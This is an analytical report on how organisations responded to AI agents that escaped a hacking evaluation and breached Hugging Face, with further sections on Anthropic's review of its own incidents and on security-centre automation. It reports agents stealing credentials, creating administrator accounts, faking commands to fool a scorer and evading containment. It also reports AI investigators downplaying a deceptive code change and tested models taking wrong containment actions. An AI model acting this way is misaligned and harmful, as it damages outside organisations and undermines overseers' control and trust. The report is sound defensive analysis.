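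The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual requests from accounts connected with Artifactory. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. At 14:43 they stole credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys. At 15:59 they took control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

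OpenAI does not say how responders spent those hours. If they spent most of them finding out which evaluation was responsible, a faster investigation would have helped, and an AI tool might have provided one. If they knew by one o'clock and then waited for permission, the company needed a clearer rule about who could decide. The later remedies address both possibilities and don't show which one occurred.

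On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. That exchange connected the two investigations, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. It then widened the shutdown. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work using that family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found one more version still running. The right to stop all use of a model is therefore incomplete without a full list of what is running.

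### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

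The review covers little about the decisions to stop or continue. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warning and the response on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts that the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The 27 June alert fell within the period, but none of the seven agreed questions concerned the conduct of OpenAI's staff. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR wrote that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

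Within those limits, the review corrected an early explanation of the break-in. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Nobody needed to know the agents' motive to stop the runs, but it matters a great deal for preventing a repeat.

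The reviewers also had to rely on AI investigators because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These investigators missed data, invented differences between datasets and, in one case, described a malicious act too charitably. METR could not rule out that they had lied. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained commands or results that the agents under investigation had faked, though every case the reviewers found was a small test.

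Even so, METR judged that the work could not have been done in the time available without AI. As in this case, an organisation that hands an investigation to such tools gets an account within days, but the people who use that account can check only some of it.

### What OpenAI promised and what it had done

On the same day in August, OpenAI published a technical report and a public account that judged its own conduct slightly differently. In the technical report, it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the public account, it said they "should" have, and also admitted that weak escalation had contributed to the incident.

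| Reform | What it settles | Status on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-based triggers | Which behaviour staff must escalate, and the response at each level | In development |
| Escalation protocol | How a warning from a monitor or an employee moves upwards | In development |
| Named response teams | Which security, safety and other teams must take part | Planned |
| Decision rights | Who may pause work, isolate systems, coordinate notifications and approve restoration | Planned |
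| Round-the-clock paging | Whom the monitors wake for the most severe alerts | In use |
| 30-minute rule | When staff must pause activity that they cannot explain away | In use |
| Automatic termination | What happens if the people paged do not answer | In development |
| Central stop tool | How responders halt evaluations across the company | In development |

The technical report lists the first four reforms under "Changes made", but the text below describes what OpenAI is developing or will do. The company had improved its alarms before it had settled who would decide how to respond to them.

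The most interesting of the finished items is the 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it, whereas the rule calls for a pause even when staff are unsure whether the alert is real. If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July and staff had been paged at once, a pause would have been due at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

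The new rule might not have changed what happened on 27 June. The responders that day explained the alarm by tracing it to a hacking test that OpenAI was running on purpose. If the rule lets staff dismiss an alert because they recognise its source, the responders would still have let the run continue. A trigger for unauthorised contact between agents would have covered what they had found. OpenAI has named such contact as an example for its list of triggers, but it was still working on the list in August.

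OpenAI already had a more cautious design for its deployed models. A monitor that OpenAI described in July can pause an agent's session by itself and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false and the work can resume. OpenAI left its deployment safeguards off in the hacking evaluation because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to switch off filters that refuse hacking requests, but a weaker reason to do without a monitor that stops an agent when it leaves the test.

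### The alert that staff acknowledged in September

On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements were made, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filter, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor detected that the model had reached an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

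OpenAI said that the failure had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Some staff may have taken the software's inaction as a sign that the run was acceptable, which would be automation bias, but one sentence from the company is weak evidence of what they were thinking. If this alert was among the most severe, the 30-minute rule should have ended the confusion two hours earlier, so either the alert did not qualify or the people on duty did not apply the rule.

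By 18 November OpenAI had built the central stop tool. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it covers every research job in which a model produces output. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing more output. Once somebody withdraws permission, output stops within 35 seconds, even if the job itself does not respond to the order.

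Two features directly address what went wrong in September. The Russian news outlet The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that the monitoring model can order a stop itself, and that if Control Room breaks down, models lose permission to run until it recovers. At the time of the report, this default covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

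CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to intervene, and that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. Cutting off a model's output does not undo what the model has already done. In July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they would still have to do that today.

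### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped much larger parts of its work. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

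In a statement that month, OpenAI said many jobs involving Astra, its next generation of models, would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. This at least gave the people who approved restarts a standard to check against. After the September escape, OpenAI paused work again, this time stopping training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

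These pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI will make large sacrifices once its leaders are convinced of a danger. But both came after agents had escaped, so they are weaker evidence of how the company treats an ambiguous early warning.

### Telling the people affected

An organisation can stop its agents and still leave a victim exposed, because the victim may need to change passwords and search its own records. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence of a connection. OpenAI took longer to give notice in an Australian case.

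ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that emerged after the Hugging Face break-in. The case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The hack took place in June, and OpenAI knew of it in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later. A hearing followed on 6 October.

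The Hugging Face case suggests that waiting for certainty before warning another company can be a mistake, even from the investigator's point of view. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face with partial evidence, and Hugging Face's reply helped establish that both companies were looking at the same attack. A company may want to be certain first because a false report would alarm people and embarrass everyone involved, but an early message can say plainly that the facts are provisional.

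The reforms of 26 August included a plan to settle who coordinates notifications "where appropriate", and OpenAI told the Australian government 15 days later. The phrase "where appropriate" does not specify who decides whether to notify, or by when. A firmer rule would name the role responsible for that decision and set a deadline that runs from the first credible evidence that an outsider has been affected, even if the investigation is unfinished. The Medicare dates do not show whether OpenAI's staff disagreed about telling the government, were still checking the facts or had no one assigned to notify it.

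### Would clearer authority have changed the outcome?

IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on how OpenAI responded. It recommends deciding in advance that staff will isolate an agent that tries to bypass controls, and will investigate before restoring its access. The dates largely support this focus on the response, because the warnings began more than six weeks before the attack.

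Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why the runs continued after people had noticed. Nobody would have had to decide whether to stop if Artifactory had been secure, but OpenAI repaired it in early July and the agents found another way out within two days. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, as *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's November statement accepted that isolation alone could not contain such models.

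Weak monitoring best explains what happened from 8 to 13 July, because even a clear decision right is useless to people who don't know that anything is happening. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in August would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim rests on the company's own retrospective test, which METR and Redwood did not check. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the same incident is a fairly easy test. A page would not have guaranteed action either, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

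A misjudgement of severity best explains what happened that day. With more authority, the on-call staff could have made the same mistake more confidently. Someone may have wanted to stop the work without knowing whether they could, like the engineer at 3 a.m., but OpenAI's published account of May to July does not describe anyone in that position.

The record shows that information was not passed on, and it contains no sign that anyone had to justify the restart. Rules set in advance could have helped with both problems. A duty to report unauthorised contact between agents would have applied in late May and again on 27 June, and a required sign-off would have applied on 7 July. If each of these three occasions had an independent 50% chance of leading to a stop that lasted until someone understood the agents' behaviour, the probability of at least one such stop would be 1 − 0.5³, or about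 88%. The real figure could be far lower because the chances were not independent. People who thought the behaviour normal in June would probably have thought so in July. Still, the case for setting triggers and restart conditions in advance is stronger than the case for authority alone.

Even if the warnings had reached OpenAI's leaders, they might have changed little. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against this. But Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, cites five people who said that staff concerns about security had reached OpenAI's executives and board. Those concerns included excessive access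 to internal documents and poor checks on software tools. They are not the missing warning from May, but the report suggests that giving staff a better way to raise warnings with leaders is not always enough.

According to ITPro, OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations assess its work from inside. One of them, Apollo Research, will see records of flagged behaviour and of interventions, which could show how often staff stopped a run when the rules called for it and how long they took.

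## Hugging Face in July 2026: an AI investigation that had to change models

OpenAI's staff had weeks of warnings about their own agents, but Hugging Face, which the agents attacked, had a weekend. Hugging Face's side of the story comes mainly from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

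The defenders relied on AI for much of the investigation, and the first models they tried would not do it.

### What AI did and what people did

A language model was already sorting Hugging Face's security alerts, separating likely signs of trouble from the daily noise. Several of these signs together revealed the intrusion. Staff then set AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The agents put the events in order, extracted traces that would help staff recognise the attacker elsewhere, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

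Fortune (2026) reports that the log contained 17,600 actions, most of which went nowhere, according to Hugging Face. Somebody still had to find the ones that had worked. A person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need about 49 hours without a break, so Hugging Face's claim that AI did in hours what usually takes days is believable. But this is the company's own estimate, and the disclosure gives no start and finish times, no comparison with people doing the same job and no count of the agents' mistakes.

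Hugging Face reconstructed the attack quickly, but on 16 July it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), a post of 3 August by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reports that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently connected with the hacking tests that the agents were trying to pass. The only customer records involved were technical data about search queries.

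Staff closed the route the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. In its disclosure, Hugging Face writes "we" throughout and does not say who approved these steps or who checked the agents' findings before anyone relied on them.

Some press coverage gave the AI more credit than the company did. An earlier report in Fortune (2026) credited GLM 5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face eventually used, with detecting the attack. The headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credited it with containment. In the disclosure, Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 only with analysing the log. A company that relied on the headline might give its AI investigator the power to shut systems down, which Hugging Face does not claim to have done.

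The staff's best decision may have been to go beyond the AI's list of credentials. They revoked the ones known to be affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. Replacing a credential that nobody stole is a nuisance, but missing a stolen one can let the intruder back in, so it makes sense to replace more credentials than the evidence supports. OpenAI provided a small outside check when it reported credentials to Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, though that doesn't show whether the AI's list or the wider replacement had caught them.

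Checking the rest of the agents' work is harder. Suppose staff read 60 random entries that the AI marked harmless and find no mistake. If 5% of the markings were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no mistakes only about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the staff could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 5%. But 5% of 17,000 entries is 850, and one overlooked success might cause another break-in. Random checks can show that a tool is broadly reliable without showing that it found everything, which is another reason for the wider replacement.

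Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. It did not say in its disclosure how long anyone took to respond that weekend, but the change suggests the old arrangement could not guarantee a quick response on a Saturday.

### Why the first models refused

The team began analyzing the logs with some of the most capable commercial models, which run on their developers' computers. This required sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and harmful code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests.

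The filters were working roughly as their designers intended. An attacker who wants to improve harmful code and a defender who wants to know what it did may submit the same text. The defender can explain who she is, but an attacker can give the same explanation, so a filter that accepted it would protect very little. Hugging Face says in the disclosure that it is not arguing against safety measures on such models. It does not name the providers but says it is giving them feedback.

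The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. "Open-weight" means that the developer has published the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it on their own. Hugging Face reports that because it ran the model on its own machines, no outside provider could block the work, and neither the attack data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company's systems.

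The second benefit can apply only to the work done on GLM 5.2. The providers had to receive the earlier requests to block them, so some attack data had presumably already been sent to them. It is not clear from the disclosure whether that data included working credentials. An engineer in a hurry is unlikely to remove passwords from a log before trying the first available tool, which is a good reason to decide beforehand where such logs may go.

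SANS, which trains security professionals, considers the refusals a more important lesson than the break-in, but it is hard to judge how much they mattered because Hugging Face gives no figure for the time it lost. A delay of a few hours in reading the log might have done little harm if staff had already cut the intruder off, but it could have done a great deal if they were still trying to find out which credentials the intruder held.

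Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to recover because hosting open-weight models is its business. A hospital or law firm in the same position would probably have had neither the hardware nor anyone who knew how to set up the model. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether organisations with less computing power could do the same. Another replied that a modest set of machines would be enough, but gave no test results.

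### What to choose before an emergency

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines. Vetting has to cover more than general ability. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that at its release GLM 5.2 scored 74.4% on one test of long software projects, a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but scored only half as high as Opus 4.8 on another. Neither test measures whether a model can find the one stolen credential among hundreds of decoys.

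An organisation can test that by taking an old incident whose full story it knows, adding decoys, giving the log to the model and counting what it misses and what it invents. The test should use a log of realistic size. GLM 5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, but many of the individual transcripts that METR and Redwood examined at OpenAI were several times longer. A log that long has to be divided among several agents, and they may miss a connection between two events if different agents read them.

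Both the model's provider and the organisation's own rules have to allow the AI to handle hostile material. The simplest way to find out whether the provider allows it is to submit a real attack log from an old case, with the secrets removed, before an incident. Some employers may forbid software from China, and a responder who discovers this during an incident will either lose time or break the rule. Running the model locally, with no internet connection, addresses the worry that it will send data abroad, but its conclusions may still be wrong.

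The rule on data should distinguish between kinds of record. For example, a company might let an outside provider see connection times and addresses but keep passwords, access keys and customers' messages on its own machines. The company should also arrange computing capacity in advance, because an investigation can need more than most victims of an attack could arrange over a weekend. METR estimates that its six-day investigation used about $400,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the reviewers could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

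Finally, the plan must include a substitute model that is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the first choice. Two commercial models with similar filters may both refuse the same log. A hosted model backed up by a local one is a better pair, provided that staff have tested both. Changing models during an investigation affects where sensitive data goes and how far people can trust the results, so the plan should name the role that may approve the change, and the record should show which model produced each finding.

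### Would special access for defenders have helped?

Providers can check in advance who is asking instead of judging each request by its text. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names two restricted programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They are meant to let approved defenders use capable models for work that the providers would not open to everyone.

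Such a programme might have spared Hugging Face the refusals, but only if the company had joined before the attack and the programme covered live attack material as well as work such as searching one's own software for flaws. The disclosure does not mention membership of either programme. Approval during the attack would probably have come too late. Membership also would not have provided the second benefit of GLM 5.2, because the data would still have gone to an outside company.

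The reviewers from METR and Redwood had a similar problem in much easier circumstances. OpenAI had invited them, but its filters for hacking-related requests still got in their way at first. OpenAI then let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, which METR calls crucial to the work. A provider can lift the restriction for people it trusts, but they may be blocked until it does. An organisation that joins one of these programmes should still test the model it expects to use on a real log.

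### Anthropic's search through 141,006 test runs

Hugging Face was investigating an outsider, whereas Anthropic had to investigate its own Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes that investigation. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July had prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from hacking tests that should have been sealed off.

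The review began on Thursday 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. On the first day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday, staff had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved, had misunderstood each other about whether the machines had internet access.

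Anthropic thus stopped when it suspected a problem and established the facts afterwards, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had let their run continue in June. It helped that Anthropic already knew what had happened at OpenAI. Anthropic was slower to warn the victims. It contacted the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and does not explain the delay. The two it reached had not noticed anything, so until then they had no reason to change their passwords.

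Nobody could have read all those transcripts in two days. At one minute each, they would take one person about 2,350 hours. Software must have done most of the sifting, but Anthropic does not say whether it was a language model or an ordinary text search. OpenAI found most of the transcripts it gave METR and Redwood with an ordinary text search for the name of the place where the agents had left their messages. A text search makes no judgments that could be biased in anyone's favor, but it finds only what somebody thought to search for.

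Interpreting the runs is more delicate than finding them. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It had told the models in the prompt that there was no internet access, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. This interpretation is reasonable for much of the evidence, but it fits less well with the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. It also suits the company, and if Claude helped to produce it, a Claude model was helping to judge other Claude models. Anthropic was arranging for METR to do its own review, with access to all the transcripts.

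### When the investigator is related to the suspect

METR and Redwood had this problem at OpenAI because they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

METR found that its AI investigators tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had written an innocent-looking description for a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, and the AI investigator wrote up the episode without making the deception clear. METR then had a second investigator, running the same model, review the behaviour. It made the account worse by suggesting that the first version might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either investigator was lying.

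Developers still have good reasons to use a related model. They can run it in-house, without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, and it may be the best model available. It is unclear whether the relationship caused the charitable judgments. METR did not run an unrelated model on the same material, and GLM 5.2 might have judged it just as charitably. Models from different companies may also share faults, since they are trained on much of the same text.

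A flat ban on related investigators would therefore be hard to justify on this evidence. A more sensible rule would depend on how easily a person can check the result. If the model's job is to find the twenty passages in which an agent used a stolen credential, a person can read those passages, although she won't know what the model left out. If its job is to decide whether the agent meant any harm, or whether the same model is safe to run again, she can check the answer only by doing the work herself. People should make those judgements from the original transcripts, and a model from another developer should read at least a sample of them.

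Some checks do not depend on trusting the investigator's judgement. To check how complete their evidence was, the METR and Redwood reviewers picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. An incident plan could require a similar test before anyone relies on an AI-built timeline.

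Hugging Face could not have followed any rule about related models that weekend, because it didn't know which model was behind the attack, and it still could not say on 16 July. The first model it asked for help may have been related to the attacking model, and GLM 5.2 turned out to be unrelated only by luck. A victim can prepare for this by keeping models from two developers ready and comparing their answers on the most important findings.

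### Keeping the suspect out of the investigation

A suspect system should not be able to read the responders' messages. The agents at OpenAI worked hard to find ways to fake or delete the transcripts they expected the scorer to read. Agents that could read the responders' plans would know which evidence to hide and when they were about to lose access.

An intruder with stolen credentials may well be able to read the company's chat and e-mail. Hugging Face's attacker had obtained credentials for several internal services, and the disclosure does not describe how the responders communicated. The usual precaution is a separate channel, with separate accounts, on a system the intruder has never been able to reach. Staff need to set it up before an incident and keep the contact list where they can find it if the main network is down.

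The evidence needs the same protection. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. Copying the logs to a separate system as soon as an alert looks serious would have avoided this doubt, and it can be done without first deciding what caused the alert.

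Even with these measures, the investigating model has to read what the suspected agents wrote. METR worried that transcripts full of agents colluding might make its own AI investigators more likely to collude. An investigating model should therefore work on copies, with no way to change the affected systems or message the agents it is studying. If reading the log does distort its judgment, the result will be a bad report, which people can check against the evidence before acting on it.

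## Security teams: automated investigation and human approval of containment

Hugging Face had to find a working AI investigator during an attack. Security teams at large organisations investigate suspected attacks every day, so they have had to decide as part of their routine work what their software may do without their approval.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of the research by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), describes how a security team of this kind, called a security operations centre, works. Detection software watches logins, network traffic and running programs, and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Junior analysts (tier 1) close each alert or pass it to tier 2 for investigation. Tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders.

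Security teams receive far more alerts than analysts can read. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, by Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim of Microsoft (2026), cites earlier research in which large organisations had up to 232 incidents (groups of related alerts) a day and never resolved 51% of them. According to the paper, large security operations centres expect to assess an incident in five to ten minutes. At that pace, 232 incidents would take 19 to 39 hours of work.

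Most of that work would turn up nothing. Ndichu and colleagues report that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large centre were linked to a real attack. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless alerts there, it would produce about 100 false alarms for every real attack. Analysts cope by silencing whole categories of alert or reading only those the software labels severe, so a skilled attacker can hide among the rest.

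A wrong response can do as much damage as an attack. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gives the examples of isolating the wrong server, which takes down a live service, and blocking the wrong web domain, which stops the business from working. Security centres therefore have as strong a reason to be careful about containment as they have to automate investigation. They also do both every day, which is probably why they have developed this division of labour further than anyone else.

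### One alert, from detection to the firewall

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a division between automated investigation and human approval, in a system designed for schools and universities. The system combines a rule engine, which applies fixed if-then rules, with a small language model that runs on the organisation's own computer.

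Suppose one address has tried hundreds of passwords on a university's student records system, and the detection software raises an alert. The automated system classifies the alert as password guessing and puts it in a queue that rejects duplicates, so that one alert can't set off two responses. The rule engine then compares the type and frequency of the activity with fixed thresholds to set the severity and choose a playbook, the response the organisation has prepared for this kind of alert. The language model has not received the alert yet, and it can't change the severity or the playbook later.

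Next, the software compares the address with a whitelist of addresses that it must never block. If the address is not on the list, the severity determines what happens:

- If it is high, the software may block the address at once, provided that the organisation's current policy allows this. The model writes its analysis afterwards.
- If it is medium, the model writes its analysis first, and the software blocks nothing until an administrator approves.
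- If it is low, the address goes on a watchlist. Further suspicious activity can raise the severity.

Suppose the rules rate this alert as medium. The address might belong to equipment that a whole computer room shares, so blocking it could cut off every student there. The software looks up a prepared note on password guessing, which covers the risk, the steps for investigating it and the conditions for lifting a block. It gives the note and the alert to the model, which explains what seems to be happening and suggests what to check. Another program then replaces any unsupported entry in the model's text with one from the rules or the note. If the model doesn't answer in time, the administrator gets the prepared note instead.

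If the administrator approves the block, the software checks the whitelist again, because somebody may have added the address in the meantime. Only one component can change the firewall, and it can impose the block for a limited time.

The system records the approval and the technical result separately, because an approved block can still fail. If a single entry marked "approved" covered both, the administrator might believe she had stopped an attack that was still going on. A reviewer could also blame her for a fault in the firewall. If the system crashes partway through a response, it restarts and checks whether the block is in place. If it can't determine this, it holds the case for a person instead of repeating the action.

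Another organisation would need to think more about two features before copying them. First, if an intruder takes over a whitelisted machine, the system won't block it, even with the administrator's approval. Somebody would have to change the whitelist first, so the organisation has to decide who may do that at night. Second, the most severe alerts get the least human review. This is reasonable when the response is a temporary block on one address, but it would be a bad rule for shutting down a database.

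All 96 functional checks gave the expected result, including 30 that tested the rule engine at and around its thresholds. This shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good, because Huynh and colleagues chose the thresholds for the experiment rather than deriving them from real traffic.

The language model did badly in a test of ten invented cases, each run three times with it and three times without it. All 30 reports produced without the model met the automatic criteria for a valid report, compared with only 18 of the 30 produced with it. When the model was used, the checking program had to intervene every time, and the analysis took about 38 seconds longer. When eight medium-risk alerts arrived together, one waited nearly two minutes before the model began processing it. Huynh and colleagues conclude that fixed rules should handle familiar alerts and that the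 model should be reserved for unfamiliar or fragmentary ones.

This is weak evidence about stronger models, because the model used, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, is tiny by current standards. The criteria also rewarded agreement with notes the researchers had written in advance. All the alerts were simulated, and no working administrator tried the system over time, so nobody knows how often it would block the wrong person.

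### When containment should wait for approval

Severity alone is a poor guide to who should approve a response. Freitas and colleagues had security researchers review the incident queues of 1,000 organisations and pick the incidents analysts should handle first. Sorting by severity placed about five of each queue's ten most urgent incidents in the top ten. Microsoft's ranking system, which also accounts for how rare each piece of evidence is, placed about nine there.

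The researchers judged urgency by factors such as the likely effect on the business, how much of the organisation the incident touched and whether the attack was still spreading. TechRadar's *Where to draw the line on AI*, an opinion piece by a teacher of digital forensics at the SANS Institute, recommends starting with uses of AI whose results people can easily review or reverse. These considerations suggest four questions to ask about any containment action. The answers differ greatly between ending a user's session, disabling the account that pays suppliers and isolating a live database.

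| Question | End a session | Disable the payments account | Isolate the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, the user logs in again | The account, yes, but perhaps not the effects of a late payment | The connection, yes, but perhaps not the lost orders |
| How much does it affect? | One person | Suppliers, and staff if it also pays wages | Every customer |
| How sure must the finding be? | A reasonable suspicion | A suspicion checked against the bank's records | Strong evidence from a trusted source |
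| How fast can harm grow? | Within minutes | At once, since a transfer may be final | Within minutes if data is leaving |
| Who approves? | Nobody, but the software reports it | The finance manager on call | The incident commander or a deputy |

Ending a session is an easy action to let software take without approval, although it achieves little if the intruder also has the password. It is harmless in small numbers, but logging out 5,000 employees at once would stop the company's work for the morning. The software should therefore need human approval above a set limit, such as 20 sessions an hour.

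The payments account is harder because wrongly leaving it open and wrongly shutting it down can both do serious harm. The organization may permanently lose money sent to a thief, or the goodwill of staff whose wages don't arrive. Software could avoid much of this dilemma by holding any payment to a new recipient until the finance manager has looked at it, and letting regular payments through. It would then need the manager's approval only to shut down the account completely.

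Speed and caution conflict most sharply over the database. If an intruder is copying customers' records, more data leaks every minute and nobody can get it back, but isolating the database stops the whole business. The organisation could let software cut only the connection the data is leaving through and require a senior person to approve anything wider. That person needs a deputy and a deadline for answering.

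### How reliable the investigation is

These levels of approval are suitable only if the AI's findings are reasonably accurate. Published accuracy scores vary greatly, largely because the AI is given the evidence in some tests and has to search for it in others.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts as real or false, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96 right. On a second set of 35 alerts, Sonnet got 89% right, but only five of those alerts were real attacks, and it missed one of them. These tests gave the models the relevant recording of network traffic with each alert, whereas a tier 1 analyst usually has to work out where to look.

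Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test that includes searching the logs. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a working security system and gave AI agents one alert at a time, with access to the surrounding logs. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from an attack. They compared five common ways of organising an agent, such as letting it search repeatedly, taking a majority vote of several investigations or having it review its own answer. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

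The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. When their searches found no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though a search can find nothing because the agent checked the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 794 test cases, tests for a related fault called alert parroting, in which an agent restates the alert without finding anything new.

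Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system that separates these jobs. One agent must commit to a proposed decision, a second agent that took no part in the reasoning challenges it, and a third judges between them. The third agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to a person. The system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, or about seven, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

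The improvement is impressive, but the researchers tested the remedy on the same alerts that had revealed the faults. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to distinguish from the harmless ones. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. That approach would fail on a network where such errors are often harmless, and the new system might do worse there too. The new system also wrongly escalated roughly 1% of the harmless alerts. In the centre that Ndichu and colleagues describe, that rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

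Barnes had four models investigate 40 simulated attacks each and also let them isolate machines, block domains and reset users' accounts. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat. But they also took wrong containment actions. The share of attacks with at least one ranged from 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Three of the four models took most of their containment actions before they had looked at trusted evidence about the target.

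Sonnet's figure is lower partly because it took no containment action in 37.5% of the attacks. When it did act, it got something wrong 72% of the time. Barnes did not compare the models with human analysts, and models released since January 2026 may be more restrained. Still, this is the most direct evidence for separating investigation from containment, because the same models that found the culprit also shut down things unrelated to the attack.

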